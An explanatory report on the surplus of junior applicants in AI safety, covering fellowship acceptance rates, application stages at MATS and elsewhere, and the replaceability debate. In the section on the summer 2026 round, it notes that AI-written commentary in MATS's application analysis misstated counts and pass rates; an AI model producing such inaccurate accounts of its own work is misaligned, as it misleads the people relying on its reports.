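# Oversupply of junior applicants in AI safety and the replaceability of new researchers

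## Junior roles in AI safety and what it means to be replaceable

AI safety is the research, engineering and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether because a system pursues aims its makers never intended or because people misuse it. The field is young and was tiny until recently. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that around 300 people were working in 2022 on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk that it destroys humanity or ruins its long-term prospects). Since then, the field's training programmes and employers have drawn many more junior applicants than they have places. A newcomer may reasonably wonder whether her work would add anything, or whether another applicant would have done it about as well. Philosophers and career advisers discuss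 this worry as "replaceability".

Much of the work in AI safety is technical. Some researchers run experiments on current models, for example to see whether a model will deceive its users or to trace the internal steps behind an answer. Others prove theorems about how future systems would behave. People in non-technical roles study regulation, advise governments, or run the organisations that employ people in the field.

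The big AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have their own safety teams. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR also do safety research, as do academic groups at Cambridge, MIT and Berkeley. Governments hire too, most visibly through the UK's AI Security Institute, and funders such as Coefficient Giving need staff to judge grant applications. 80,000 Hours divides research roles into leads, who propose projects and manage a team, and contributors, who carry out the research. Junior applicants mostly compete to become contributors.

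### The usual route in

Most people start with an introductory course. A typical one is BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety*, which is free and involves 30 hours of online study in small groups over six days or six weeks. It suits people who already know some machine learning and want an overview of the open problems.

The next step is a small project with some guidance. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project* takes 25 hours, with a one-hour check-in each week, and is also free. It is meant to give course graduates and early researchers evidence that they can finish a piece of research, which employers and fellowships will want to see. SPAR and AI Safety Camp run part-time programmes for people at the same stage.

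The next step is a fellowship, a fixed-term programme, usually of a few months, in which a newcomer does research under a mentor. Competition gets fierce at this stage. The best-known fellowship is run by MATS, a nonprofit that has trained 631 people since late 2021. For the cohort that runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027, in Berkeley and London, MATS offers each fellow $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel and help with a visa. It also provides a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month for technical projects and up to $8,000 for others. The mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and similar organisations. The stipend has risen quickly, from $15,000 for the summer 2026 cohort to $19,200 for the 12 weeks in 2027.

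Fellows work fairly independently. MATS (2026) told prospective applicants that most fellows scope a project with their mentor in the early weeks, write a research plan, and present a poster at a symposium at the end. A research manager, separate from the mentor, checks in regularly and helps when a project stalls. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. About three-quarters of them continue into it, so most people who get into the 12-week fellowship do closer to a year of supervised research. The people who decide on extensions consider the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's written plan and poster.

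The application has several rounds, starting with a form that takes an hour or two. Applicants who pass this round face some mix of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on which mentors they applied to.

AI companies also run their own fellowships. Anthropic's lasts four months. The company pairs fellows with its researchers, who pitch projects for them to choose from, and pays about $15,000 a month for computing. More than 200 people have gone through the programme since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full-time.

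MATS reports that 75% of the fellows who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. That figure is high, but it doesn't show how many of them would have entered the field without MATS, or who would hold their jobs if they had not taken them.

People don't have to take the career steps in order. 80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers that they could apply for contributor jobs right away, and reports that some exceptionally talented people have moved from other quantitative fields in less than a year. MATS takes researchers with no background in machine learning if they reason well, and has opened a track for field-building, which means bringing people into the field, training them and connecting them to jobs.

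### Replaceability, displacement and the margin

Medical school makes a clean example, because in England the government fixes the number of places. According to the Office for Students' *Funding for medicine and dentistry*, the limit for English medical schools is 8,126 new students a year from 2025–26 until ministers change it, and the regulator cuts the number of students it will fund at any school that persistently goes over its share. Demand has no effect on that number within a given year. UCAS, the admissions service, counted 23,350 applicants to medicine at the deadline for 2025 entry and 25,770 a year later. The English limit stayed where it was. (Dividing one figure by the other would be a mistake, since UCAS counts applicants to courses throughout the UK.)

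Suppose a medical school with 200 places admits its 200 top-ranked applicants, including a student called Amira, who is ranked 150th. If Amira had not applied, the person ranked 201st would also have got in. That person is her **next-best candidate**, the one who would get the place if she were not available. (The person ranked 151st gets in either way.) Amira's entry keeps the next-best candidate out without changing the number of students, which is called **displacement**. Her **replaceability** is the degree to which that person would have done the same work about as well. If the two would make equally good doctors, Amira is fully replaceable and patients gain nothing from her having applied, but they gain a lot if the other person would have been a much worse doctor.

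A **marginal entrant** is one additional person who joins the pool of applicants, as distinct from the average person already in it. Suppose Oxford's medical school has 200 places and one more student applies this year. If the school ranks him 600th, nothing changes for anyone else. If it ranks him 90th, he takes the place of the applicant who would have been 200th. The school trains 200 doctors in both cases. Because the number of places is fixed, it would be wrong to credit the extra applicant with a share of the patients an average graduate treats over a career.

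The displaced student may take a place at Sheffield and push out someone there, who then goes to Leicester. Todd (2012), in his thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference*, called this the Iteration Effect. He argues that a "Simple Analysis", which compares a person only with her immediate replacement, misses the chain of replacements that follows. His "Sophisticated Analysis" considers each step of that chain. In the medical case, the chain ends with somebody who does not get a place that year, and what he does next should be counted too.

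The philosopher William MacAskill gives the best-known academic statement of the argument in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He imagines Sophie, a doctor with a charity in a poor country, who saves ten lives a week. Such jobs are competitive, so if she turned hers down, the charity would hire someone else, perhaps a slightly less efficient doctor who would save nine. Sophie therefore saves one more life a week than her replacement would. The blogger jefftk, in *Replaceability*, makes the same distinction between the good that happens through a person and the good that happens because of her choice.

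The example assumes that someone else will fill the post and that the charity selects well enough for its first choice to be a little better than its second. The numbers are made up, which is fair in a thought experiment, but the result depends on them. In Sophie's case, nine-tenths of the benefit would have happened without her. A few paragraphs later, in a rough calculation about a typical graduate, MacAskill assumes that half would. On that assumption, Sophie would save five lives a week rather than one. We can't tell from the logic of replaceability alone which assumption is closer to the truth for a given job.

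80,000 Hours spread the replaceability argument in its early years but later thought it had oversold the idea. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives three reasons why a person may be less replaceable than she seems: the employer may find nobody else at the same salary and leave the post empty, the top candidate may be a good deal better than the next, and the person who would otherwise have taken the job is free to do something useful elsewhere. It also apologises, because its author feared that the simple version of the argument had put some people off applying to organisations where they would have done a lot of good.

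In ordinary use, a person is highly replaceable if a substitute would do about as well. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money), defines replaceability as the degree to which a role's impact would vary if the next most likely candidate held it. Taken literally, this definition reverses the scale, since a large variation would mean that the person is hard to replace.

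Unlike in English medicine, no minister sets the number of places in AI safety. MATS, for example, chose to expand to three cohorts a year in 2026. It is an open question whether more applicants cause more places to be created, and much of the disagreement about replaceability depends on the answer.

### Three questions that people run together

The field needs more people if nobody is studying some important problems, whatever the state of the job market.

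How many people an organisation can use depends on its money, management and time. A research group may have a list of twenty neglected problems but only one person able to supervise a beginner. Its supervision capacity, meaning the number of junior people its experienced staff can train and manage well, then limits hiring, and an extra hire might even slow the group down. In one guide, 80,000 Hours describes a strong need for skilled researchers and engineers, and also says that a shortage of managers makes it hard to get a job in technical safety research. Both can be true because the amount of work that needs doing doesn't determine how many people organisations can manage.

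Whether a particular person should apply depends on how good she is likely to be at the work, what she would do otherwise, and what she would have to give up to apply. A first-round form takes only an hour or two, but a year of unpaid preparation is a large sacrifice, and someone with a useful career already under way gives up more than a student does.

The medical case shows how the answers can differ. In 2023 the National Health Service announced a plan to train more doctors, so the country needed them. An English medical school that has filled its quota still cannot take an extra funded student, yet a gifted school-leaver who wants to be a doctor should very probably apply anyway. It is therefore a mistake to infer from the need for doctors that any given applicant will add one, or from full medical schools that the country has enough.

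### The puzzle

People in AI safety often say both that the field is short of talent and that it has more qualified applicants than places. MATS describes reducing the risks of powerful AI as one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges. Yet MATS and similar programs turn away many qualified applicants, and some fellowships accept only a few percent of applicants.

Organisations were reporting a shortage of talent while job seekers struggled to get hired even before the present rush of applicants. The forum post *Replaceability concerns and possible responses* reports a survey in which effective altruism organisations rated how much various shortages held them back, from 0 to 4. They gave lack of talent 2.8 and lack of funding 1.5, and another survey in 2019 found much the same. The post contrasts this with the account of a frustrated job seeker who knew several people in the top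 5% of their course at highly competitive universities, or in highly competitive subjects, and who thought his own trouble getting hired was not unusual. Both accounts may be accurate, since we can't tell from the rating what sort of people the organisations were missing, or from the rejections whether employers lacked money, managers or confidence in their own judgement of candidates.

There are three views on how much additional junior applicants contribute to AI safety. The first is that an additional junior entrant mostly displaces another qualified person, and so adds little. The second is that the strongest candidates are so much better than the next-best that hiring them adds a great deal, even when the pool is crowded. The third is that the real shortage is of senior people who can supervise, and that more junior applicants will do little to relieve it. Which view is closest to the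 truth depends on how well programmes can tell better candidates from worse ones, whether the number of places grows with applications, and what people do after a rejection.

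## How many people apply for each place

An **acceptance rate** is the number of offers a programme makes in one round divided by the number of applicants in that round. At MATS, it fell from 33% in summer 2022 to under 6% in summer 2026, and several other fellowships now accept a smaller share. It is hard to judge from these rates how many capable people go without a place, because the same person may apply to several programmes, many applicants are not ready for the work, and some programmes leave places empty.

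### MATS from 2022 to 2025

MATS first took open applications in summer 2022. Ryan Kidd, who has steered its strategy since that year, put the acceptance rate for that round at 33% in the discussion below his essay *AI safety undervalues founders*. In summer 2023, MATS accepted 69 of 461 applicants, or 15%, according to a retrospective that its staff published on the EA Forum. It also accepted 15% of the 429 applicants for winter 2023–24. Kidd puts the rate for summer 2025 at 4.3%.

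The 4.3% rate counts everyone who submitted the first form. Among people who completed every stage, Kidd puts the rate at about 7%. So roughly four in ten of those who started never finished, because they gave up or MATS had already rejected them. Since the rate for the same round depends on which applicants are counted, two programmes' rates are comparable only if both count applicants from the same stage.

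An applicant's chances also depended on the mentor. In summer 2023, acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 31% across MATS's 15 mentors, and one mentor took nobody because no application was good enough. The following winter, rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%, with an average of 15%.

MATS has become more selective about mentors too. According to Kidd, it accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026. The number of places for junior people therefore depends partly on which mentors MATS accepts.

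### The summer 2026 round, stage by stage

MATS's *Summer 2026* page describes a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest up to then. The most detailed count of its applicants is in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one of 31 analyses of MATS's application records. The analysis is unsigned, and a language model seems to have written at least part of the set. In the overview, MATS (2026), a note about a faulty form ends with "Saved to project memory", which reads like the output of an AI coding assistant.

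The commentary doesn't always match the counts. According to the commentary, about 600 people reached the third stage, but the count is 804. The commentary also describes the compute infrastructure track as having a higher pass rate than the empirical track at most stages, but by the counts its pass rate was lower at every stage. The counts are more reliable than the commentary because they add up and fit the cohort size on MATS's own site.

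In the first stage, 2,203 people described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, which left 1,991.

In the second stage, language models graded the remaining applications, and 1,187 people were removed, more than in any other stage. For the empirical track, which about three-quarters of applicants chose, research skills made up 50% of the total score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Half of the technical score was for machine-learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics. MATS multiplied the research score by 0.85 if a person's experience was in an adjacent area and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. For example, if a biologist got 80 out of 100 on all three parts but her experience counted as distant, her research score would fall to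 48 and her total from 80 to 64.

In the third stage, the remaining 804 people applied to particular mentors or research groups. Mentors invited 519 of them to a work test or interview and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126 of the 189 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. The acceptance rate was 5.7% for all applicants and about 16% for those who reached the third stage.

### Other fellowships

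The part-time programme SPAR is easier to get into. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide from 2026, gives a rate of about 20% for autumn 2025 among people who applied to three to five projects. The same guide reports that Anthropic's fellowship had 32 participants that autumn from more than 2,000 applications, which is at most 1.6%. (If some people turned Anthropic down, it made more than 32 offers and its acceptance rate was a little higher.)

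The blogger yeedrag, who applied to seven programmes in one season, gives acceptance rates of about 18% for SPAR and about 1% for ERA, a full-time fellowship in Cambridge. These second-hand figures are weaker evidence than a programme's own count, though the two SPAR figures agree closely.

Pivotal runs a nine-week fellowship in London for about 25 people at a time. It puts its own acceptance rate at about 3% and those of similar programmes at 1% to 5%. A 3% rate implies around 800 applicants for a cohort of 25. Pivotal has also used an estimate of 3.5%, which would imply about 700.

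OpenAI (2026) opened applications in April for a safety fellowship running from September 2026 to February 2027, but did not announce how many people it would take. Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 programmes, gives cohort sizes of 12 to 16 for LASR Labs, a research programme in London, and 30 for ARENA, a month-long course in machine-learning engineering. Thomas-Walters adds that all 17 reject a large majority of applicants. That may be too sweeping, since the 17 include BlueDot, and the *Roadmap* guide describes BlueDot's introductory courses as easy to get into.

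The broadest estimate comes from Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring and training in the field. Żurek reports, from her own research into the programmes, that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. She also expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026. These figures are compatible because there are many fellowships and the large ones aren't always the most selective. For example, SPAR, the largest part-time programme in the *Roadmap* guide by number of participants, accepts nearly one applicant in five.

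A dash in the table marks a figure that the source does not give.

| Programme | Round | Applicants | Places | Acceptance rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Summer 2022 | – | – | 33% | Kidd, under *AI safety undervalues founders* |
| MATS | Summer 2023 | 461 | 69 | 15% | MATS staff, on the EA Forum |
| MATS | Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 15% | MATS |
| MATS | Winter 2024–25 | – | 77 | – | MATS |
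| MATS | Summer 2025 | – | – | 4.3% | Kidd, under *AI safety undervalues founders* |
| SPAR | Autumn 2025 | – | – | 18–20% | *Roadmap* and yeedrag, second-hand |
| Anthropic Fellows | Autumn 2025 | Over 2,000 | 32 | At most 1.6% | *Roadmap*, second-hand |
| ERA | 2025–26 season | – | – | About 1% | yeedrag, second-hand |
| MATS | Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 120 (126 offers) | 5.7% | MATS for places, MATS for the rest |
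| Pivotal | Summer 2026 | – | About 25 | About 3% | Pivotal |
| Research fellowships overall | 2026 | – | 2,000–2,500 | Many below 3% | Żurek |

Pivotal's rough guess is that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes stayed about the same over two years, because the programmes added places as interest grew. Pivotal itself grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

MATS's record only partly supports this guess. Between summer 2023 and summer 2026, its applicants increased almost fivefold while the number it accepted almost doubled, so its acceptance rate fell by more than half. But all of that fall happened by summer 2025, and the rate rose slightly over the following year, which roughly matches what Pivotal describes.

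### One person, many applications

The share of applicants who get a fellowship can be much higher than each fellowship's acceptance rate, because one person can apply to several. Suppose that 1,000 people all apply to the same five fellowships, each of which has 30 places. Each fellowship accepts 3% of its applicants, but if nobody takes more than one place, 150 people get in, which is 15%.

The 15% is an upper limit. If all five fellowships choose the same 30 people and don't replace those who decline, only 30 people get a place and the figure drops back to 3%. If every fellowship chose at random, about 14% of people would get at least one offer (1 − 0.97⁵). Real fellowships look for similar qualities, so their offers will overlap more than random ones would. Waiting lists raise the share of people who get a place, because a declined place can go to somebody else.

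The blogger yeedrag's season shows how this can happen. Yeedrag spent about 60 hours on seven applications and received three offers, from SPAR, ERA and Astra, a full-time fellowship in Berkeley. After accepting Astra's offer, yeedrag withdrew from LASR before the final interview, which left one fewer competitor for the people still in that round. One successful applicant's account can't tell us how many applications a typical applicant sends, but it does show why sending several is tempting. Yeedrag could reuse answers written for MATS with little change, and Astra accepted the references and coding-test score from the MATS application.

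Programmes are also making it easier to apply. Pivotal cut its main form to under an hour for most people, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. This saves applicants time, but it probably also brings in more applications. Acceptance rates can then fall even if the number of places and the number of people looking for one stay the same.

People also reapply, so someone who fails to get into MATS in the summer and tries again for the autumn is counted in both rounds. To find out how many people are looking for places, programmes would have to match names across rounds and organisations.

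Double counting can even happen within a single round. MATS applicants in summer 2026 chose an average of 1.6 tracks each. Adding up the offers by track gives 186, but only 126 people received offers.

The estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows may also count some people more than once. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay collected the career histories of more than 600 alumni and looked for people who had gone through more than one programme. He found 13 links between MATS and SPAR, and another 13 between ERA and the fellowship at GovAI, a research institute for AI governance. The *Roadmap* guide tells beginners that they will probably need several part-time fellowships in a row. A person who finishes SPAR in the spring and MATS in the summer fills two places, so the number of new researchers is smaller than the number of places.

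### How many applicants could do the work

Suppose a fellowship accepts 30 of its 1,000 applicants. If 40 of the 1,000 could do the work well, the fellowship turns away ten capable people. If 400 could, it turns away 370. The acceptance rate is 3% in both cases, but a new applicant is far more replaceable in the second.

Applicants vary a lot. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 forum post, separates near misses, who would have been a good fit if there had been room, from people who need more training, people who applied to the wrong track, and people who would probably not fit even with training. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd described employers who have money and a clear need for staff but find that "people are not at our bar". His programme, MATS, exists to bring people up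 to that bar, so he has some interest in saying this, but he was reporting what hiring managers had told MATS.

The MATS counts for summer 2026 show roughly how much the number of candidates per offer depends on who is considered a serious candidate. For each offer, there were between 17 and 18 applicants, about six people who reached the third stage, about four whom a mentor invited to a work test or interview, and 1.5 whom at least one mentor ranked.

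The largest of these figures exaggerates the competition because it includes people who did not meet the minimum standard. The smallest probably understates it. A mentor with room for two fellows has little reason to rank twenty people, so some applicants whom no mentor ranked may have been good enough. Even so, 63 people whom at least one mentor had ranked went onto the waiting list. If they would have done nearly as well as the people who got offers, many successful applicants were highly replaceable. Whether they would have depends on how well MATS distinguishes better researchers from worse ones when it selects fellows.

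MATS already had more capable applicants than it could take in winter 2023–24, when its acceptance rate was still 15%. In their account of that round, MATS's staff called the people they narrowly rejected "generally quite talented" and explained that MATS had too little money and mentor time to accept every good applicant.

### Places that stay empty

Żurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they could take. She identified roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work, and at least a few of them left places unfilled despite receiving plenty of applications. She suspects they had trouble finding applicants who met the basic requirements.

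A programme can reject 97% of its applicants and still have room for another strong one. If a fellowship has 30 places but accepts only 25 people, the people it accepts haven't displaced anyone it rejects, and one more strong applicant would fill an empty place.

However, the empty places do not prove that capable applicants are scarce. The selectors may have set the bar too high or missed people who would have done well. Żurek also worries about this, because staff at a programme that receives thousands of applications have little time to read each one.

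### Openings for permanent jobs

For permanent jobs, job boards show the number of openings but not the number of applicants. The forum post *Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists?* (2023) counted 110 AI safety and policy roles on the 80,000 Hours job board in May 2023. Of these, 72 were in research or software engineering, 40 in operations and 15 in policy, with some roles in more than one category. The number of actual vacancies was lower, because six of the research and engineering listings only invited expressions of interest and nine of the operations listings were general applications not tied to a specific post.

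Only 28 of the research and software roles were entry-level jobs in the United States. American universities produced more than 65,000 computer science graduates a year, so the post's author reasoned that there would be a massive surplus of labour even if fewer than 1% of them wanted to work in AI safety. At 1%, there would have been about 650 graduates for 28 jobs, or 23 for each. But the author claims no inside knowledge of the field, and the 1% is hypothetical, so the calculation shows only how easily a small field could be swamped.

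The number of openings has grown since then. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* gives an average of 63 new AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, followed by a record in January 2025. These figures count new listings each month, so they aren't directly comparable with the 110 roles on the board at one time in May 2023. 80,000 Hours says it has become better at adding jobs to the board, which may explain some of the increase.

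At the 2024 rate, the board would list about 1,260 roles in a year. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. The years differ, some fellows are counted twice, and others will go on to a doctorate or another fellowship, so the gap does not mean that half the fellows will be without work. But the 1,260 roles include jobs in policy and operations, and few are open to beginners. Most require one to nine years of experience.

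Evidence on the number of applicants for these jobs is mostly anecdotal. Żurek has heard that many openings for generalists, who run operations and field-building, attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

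## The case that a new entrant mostly displaces someone else

When hundreds of people want the same post, one of them will almost certainly fill it whether or not any particular person applies. The argument that one more junior entrant adds little to AI safety starts from this. The argument predates the rush of applicants. The people who first popularised it were asking whether an altruistic graduate should work for a charity or earn a lot of money and give it away.

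### Where the argument came from

*Just what is making a difference*, an early 80,000 Hours blog post, begins with a hypothetical car crash. You come round to find your mother badly hurt and paramedics about to treat her. You push them aside and give first aid yourself. She survives, but you permanently damage her spine. You saved her life, but the paramedics would have saved it too and she would have recovered fully, so the difference you made was the injury.

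The post then applies this to careers. Jobs that people consider ethical tend to be very competitive, so if you turn one down, somebody nearly as good will take it. Unless you have unusual talents, the difference you would make is "almost zero". 80,000 Hours now labels the post out of date.

80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect* uses the same reasoning to ask whether an altruist may become an investment banker, assuming banking does harm. If he turned the job down, another applicant would do the harm instead and would probably give far less to charity. The altruist might donate half his income, while the top fifth of spenders give away about 0.4% of what they spend. If the banker is excused most of the harm because someone else would have done it, an aid worker loses most of the credit for the same reason. Both conclusions assume that the next applicant would do the job about as well,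 and the only support the post gives for this is an impression that the choice between top candidates is "probably pretty random".

MacAskill's 2014 paper gives four arguments for earning money to give away. The first three are that a high earner can pay for more than one charity worker, choose the best charities, and switch if she changes her mind about which those are. The fourth is replaceability, which he illustrates with an imaginary doctor, Sophie. If she joins a charity, she changes who works there, whereas her donations would let it hire additional people.

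MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate would do 40 times as much good by donating as by working for a charity. She could pay for two workers instead of being one, at charities ten times as cost-effective, and half the good done in her charity job would have happened anyway (2 × 10 × 2 = 40). Replaceability contributes a factor of two, compared with ten for the choice of charity. Even after accounting for replaceability, half the good done in her charity job remains, which is far more than "almost zero". MacAskill also concedes in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complicated than in Sophie's case.

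### Second thoughts at 80,000 Hours

MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, wanted to know what economists would make of the idea. The resulting article, 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), examines how many extra jobs of a given kind are created when one more person offers to do them. The number is usually between zero and one. It is close to zero for British barristers, because the number of training positions is more or less fixed each year, so a new entrant mostly displaces someone else. It may be close to one at an employer like GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had trouble finding people who met its criteria and probably hired anyone who did, so the displacement argument is weak there.

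In the apology that 80,000 Hours published in 2015, Todd described two ways in which people had misused the replaceability argument. Some decided that the harm they did in a job didn't matter because someone else would do it anyway. Others decided, for the same reason, that they would achieve little at an excellent nonprofit. Both went too far, because the argument shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, and half of a large benefit is still a large benefit. Todd admitted that the organisation had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically almost nothing. He thought it might have been better not to draw attention to the idea at all.

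He returned to it in a podcast interview by Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*. There he divides a person's actual impact by her apparent impact. If a surgeon seems to save 100 lives but 90 of those patients would have lived anyway, the result is 10%. To estimate the figure for a real job, he would consider four things:

- how much less good an extra worker does than the average one
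- how far an extra willing worker increases the number whom employers hire
- whether some people do far more good than their pay reflects
- what the displaced person does next

He guessed that the second of these averaged one half, which Koehler called "suspiciously convenient". Todd thought replaceability was usually too small and uncertain a correction to drive a career choice, and that people should give more weight to how good the organisation is and how well the job suits them.

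Earlier in the conversation, Koehler had raised the case that matters most for AI safety today. If there are only a hundred opportunities to do great work and you take the last one, the person you displace has no comparable opportunity to move to. Todd agreed that you would then be more replaceable, although the other person could still take an ordinary job and donate part of their salary.

AI safety fellowships, at least, no longer take everyone who is good enough. In summer 2026, MATS waitlisted 63 people whom mentors had ranked. Near the start of the conversation, Todd had described technical AI safety as a field in which anyone above a certain level of skill could usually get a job. In such a field, a capable newcomer would displace nobody. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* fits the more competitive situation in fellowships, since it steers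 readers towards neglected problems on the grounds that, in a crowded area, someone else would probably have done the same work soon afterwards.

### The net effect of taking a post

Suppose a safety nonprofit offers a research post to Maya, and its next-best candidate is Tom. The net effect of her taking it is:

(Maya's output in the post − Tom's output in the post) + (Tom's output elsewhere − Maya's output elsewhere)

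Suppose Maya would produce 10 units of useful work a year in the post and Tom would produce 8. If Maya takes it, Tom will do something else worth 5. If Tom takes it, Maya will do something else worth 3. The net effect of Maya taking the post is (10 − 8) + (5 − 3) = 4 units a year.

We can check this by adding up what Maya and Tom produce. If Maya takes the post, she produces 10 there and Tom produces 5 elsewhere, for a total of 15. If Tom takes it, he produces 8 and Maya produces 3 elsewhere, for a total of 11. Maya's taking the post therefore adds 4. Crediting her with all 10 ignores the 8 that Tom would have produced in the post, and crediting her with only the difference of 2 ignores what each of them would produce elsewhere.

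The result depends heavily on what happens to Tom:

| What happens | Total if Maya takes the post | Total if she doesn't | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom does other work worth 5 | 10 + 5 = 15 | 8 + 3 = 11 | 4 |
| Tom finds nothing useful to do | 10 | 8 + 3 = 11 | −1 |
| Tom takes a job in which Priya would have produced 4, and she finds nothing useful | 10 + 5 = 15 | 8 + 4 + 3 = 15 | 0 |
| Tom was never going to take the post, which would have stayed empty | 10 + 5 = 15 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 7 |

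In the second row, Maya is the better researcher and the nonprofit is right to prefer her, but the world would be slightly better off if she did her other job and Tom took the post. The third row is a short version of the chain of replacements that Todd described in his thesis. Tom does productive work, but he displaces Priya to do it.

The formula also assumes that Maya and Tom agree on what is useful. *Replaceability with differing priorities*, a forum post, points out that someone who takes a job from an equally suitable person may mostly be advancing the displaced person's priorities. If Tom goes to work on animal welfare instead, he may well value that work at 5. If Maya values it at only 1, the net effect by her values falls from 4 to 0.

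People who worry about displacement may be claiming that a new entrant adds almost nothing, or only that she adds much less than the work she visibly does. In the first row of the table, Maya adds 4 out of 10, so only the weaker claim is true there.

The strong claim holds only if the two halves of the formula sum to roughly zero. This happens most simply when the next-best candidate would do the job about as well as the entrant and, once displaced, does work no more useful than what the entrant gave up. A surplus of applicants makes the second condition more likely because the displaced candidate has fewer good alternatives. It makes the first more likely only if the best candidates are close in ability, which many employers dispute.

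The weak claim requires only that a reasonably good substitute exists and, if turned down, doesn't move on to something nearly as valuable as the post. This is probably true of many junior places in AI safety. If one of Pivotal's fellows had not applied, for example, the programme would very likely have found someone decent among the hundreds it turned away.

### What the applicants say

Many job seekers have concluded from repeated rejection that there is a surplus of applicants. Siobhan Ball had applied for about 25 jobs related to effective altruism when she wrote *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* (2025). Every listing had attracted hundreds of candidates, and one, at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), more than 1,200. She thought most of the applicants could do the jobs well enough that long hiring rounds were hard to justify. She also knew a woman who had spent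 eight years at a leading organisation and was now competing with newcomers for her next post.

These were mostly jobs in fields such as communications and fundraising, so they are weaker evidence about technical research. But *Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists?* had expressed a similar view of AI safety in 2023. Written from outside the field, it suggested that the main problem was more plausibly a lack of funding and jobs than a lack of interested young people.

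Nicolae made a fuller version of the applicants' argument in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, posted on the EA Forum in February 2026. He could not reconcile urgent calls for more people with the fact that every role on the 80,000 Hours job board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials. He asked why the organisations, some of which had plenty of money, did not create more jobs if the problems were so pressing and so many exceptional people wanted to work on them.

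Conor, who manages the job board, gave two reasons. Applicants with excellent credentials often don't fit the roles, which require particular skills and a lot of background knowledge. An organisation may also be unable to manage more people, even when the problem it works on requires them, because new staff are very hard to bring in and coordinate.

Nicolae did not think the first reason showed a shortage. An employer with 300 good applicants will choose the person who can start fastest with the least supervision, and can pass over someone who would be great after a few months of training. He contrasted this with technology companies during the pandemic, which expanded quickly and hired people who were not perfect fits because they needed staff. On the second reason, he asked why funders don't spend more on middle managers and training if management is the obstacle.

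Whether an applicant is a good "fit" depends partly on how many people the employer can choose from. A hospital with one applicant for a nursing job will teach her its computer system, while a hospital with fifty can insist on someone who already knows it. Demanding job requirements therefore don't show that capable people are scarce. They also don't show that the rejected applicants would have done equally well, since an employer may be choosy because the differences between applicants matter.

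The comparison with technology companies is weaker. One commenter in the discussion pointed out that Google had nearly 50,000 employees in 2013 and could take more risks on any one hire than a small organisation can. If a nonprofit with ten staff hires badly, the new employee may take up much of the director's year. Another commenter added that an organisation can hire so many people that it spends more on them than their work is worth.

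AI safety also does some of what Nicolae asks for. A commenter mentioned that MATS and BlueDot already train people for the field. MATS pays its fellows a stipend, which suggests that there is demand for more researchers. But the person the commenter was replying to thought that such programmes suited only the extremely skilled, and MATS's acceptance rate of under 6% somewhat supports that. A newcomer who wants training may first have to displace someone else to get it.

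Employers sometimes fail to fill posts. Lauren, replying to Ball on behalf of an animal advocacy job board, gave figures for roughly 3,000 jobs that the board published from 2021 to 2024. Employers had reposted 18% of the 380 or so that her organisation classed as high-impact, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Some reposts may not reflect a failed search, since a role can reappear because someone left, and animal advocacy is a different field. But if even half of those reposts followed a failed search, about one in eleven high-impact posts stayed empty for a while, and a suitable applicant for one of them would have displaced nobody. That counts against the strong claim as a general rule, though the claim could still hold for the great majority of posts, which employers filled the first time.

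The number of applicants also overstates the serious competition. One commenter was sure that more than 800 of the 1,200 applications to Open Philanthropy were hopeless, many automated or copied and pasted. Ball replied that enough talent remained without those. She may be right, since 400 serious candidates would still be a lot for one round, but neither had seen the applications.

### Whether recruiters mislead people

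Some of the applicants' anger is about honesty. Ball warned that repeated calls to consider an impactful career could start to look "pyramid-schemey" if the movement can't employ the people it attracts. In the 2026 discussion, a commenter compared recruiters to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. Even if the tacos are as good as advertised, the people who drove across town will be annoyed, and some won't come back. The commenter thought the restaurant could keep advertising if it said it had tacos for only the first 50 customers. Someone else added that job seekers must also explain why they want the work, in slightly different words each time.

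Conor had made his defence under Ball's post the year before, arguing that even if the movement has enough people, the problems it works on still need more. He and a colleague also urged job seekers to look beyond effective altruism organisations, and the colleague pointed out that the board listed 715 jobs at the time. These points are fair, but someone who reads that the world needs more people working on AI will reasonably take it to mean that she has a decent chance of a job. One commenter, who had small children, a demanding job and no elite degree, said that if organisations could fill their posts with recent graduates of top colleges, she would like to know.

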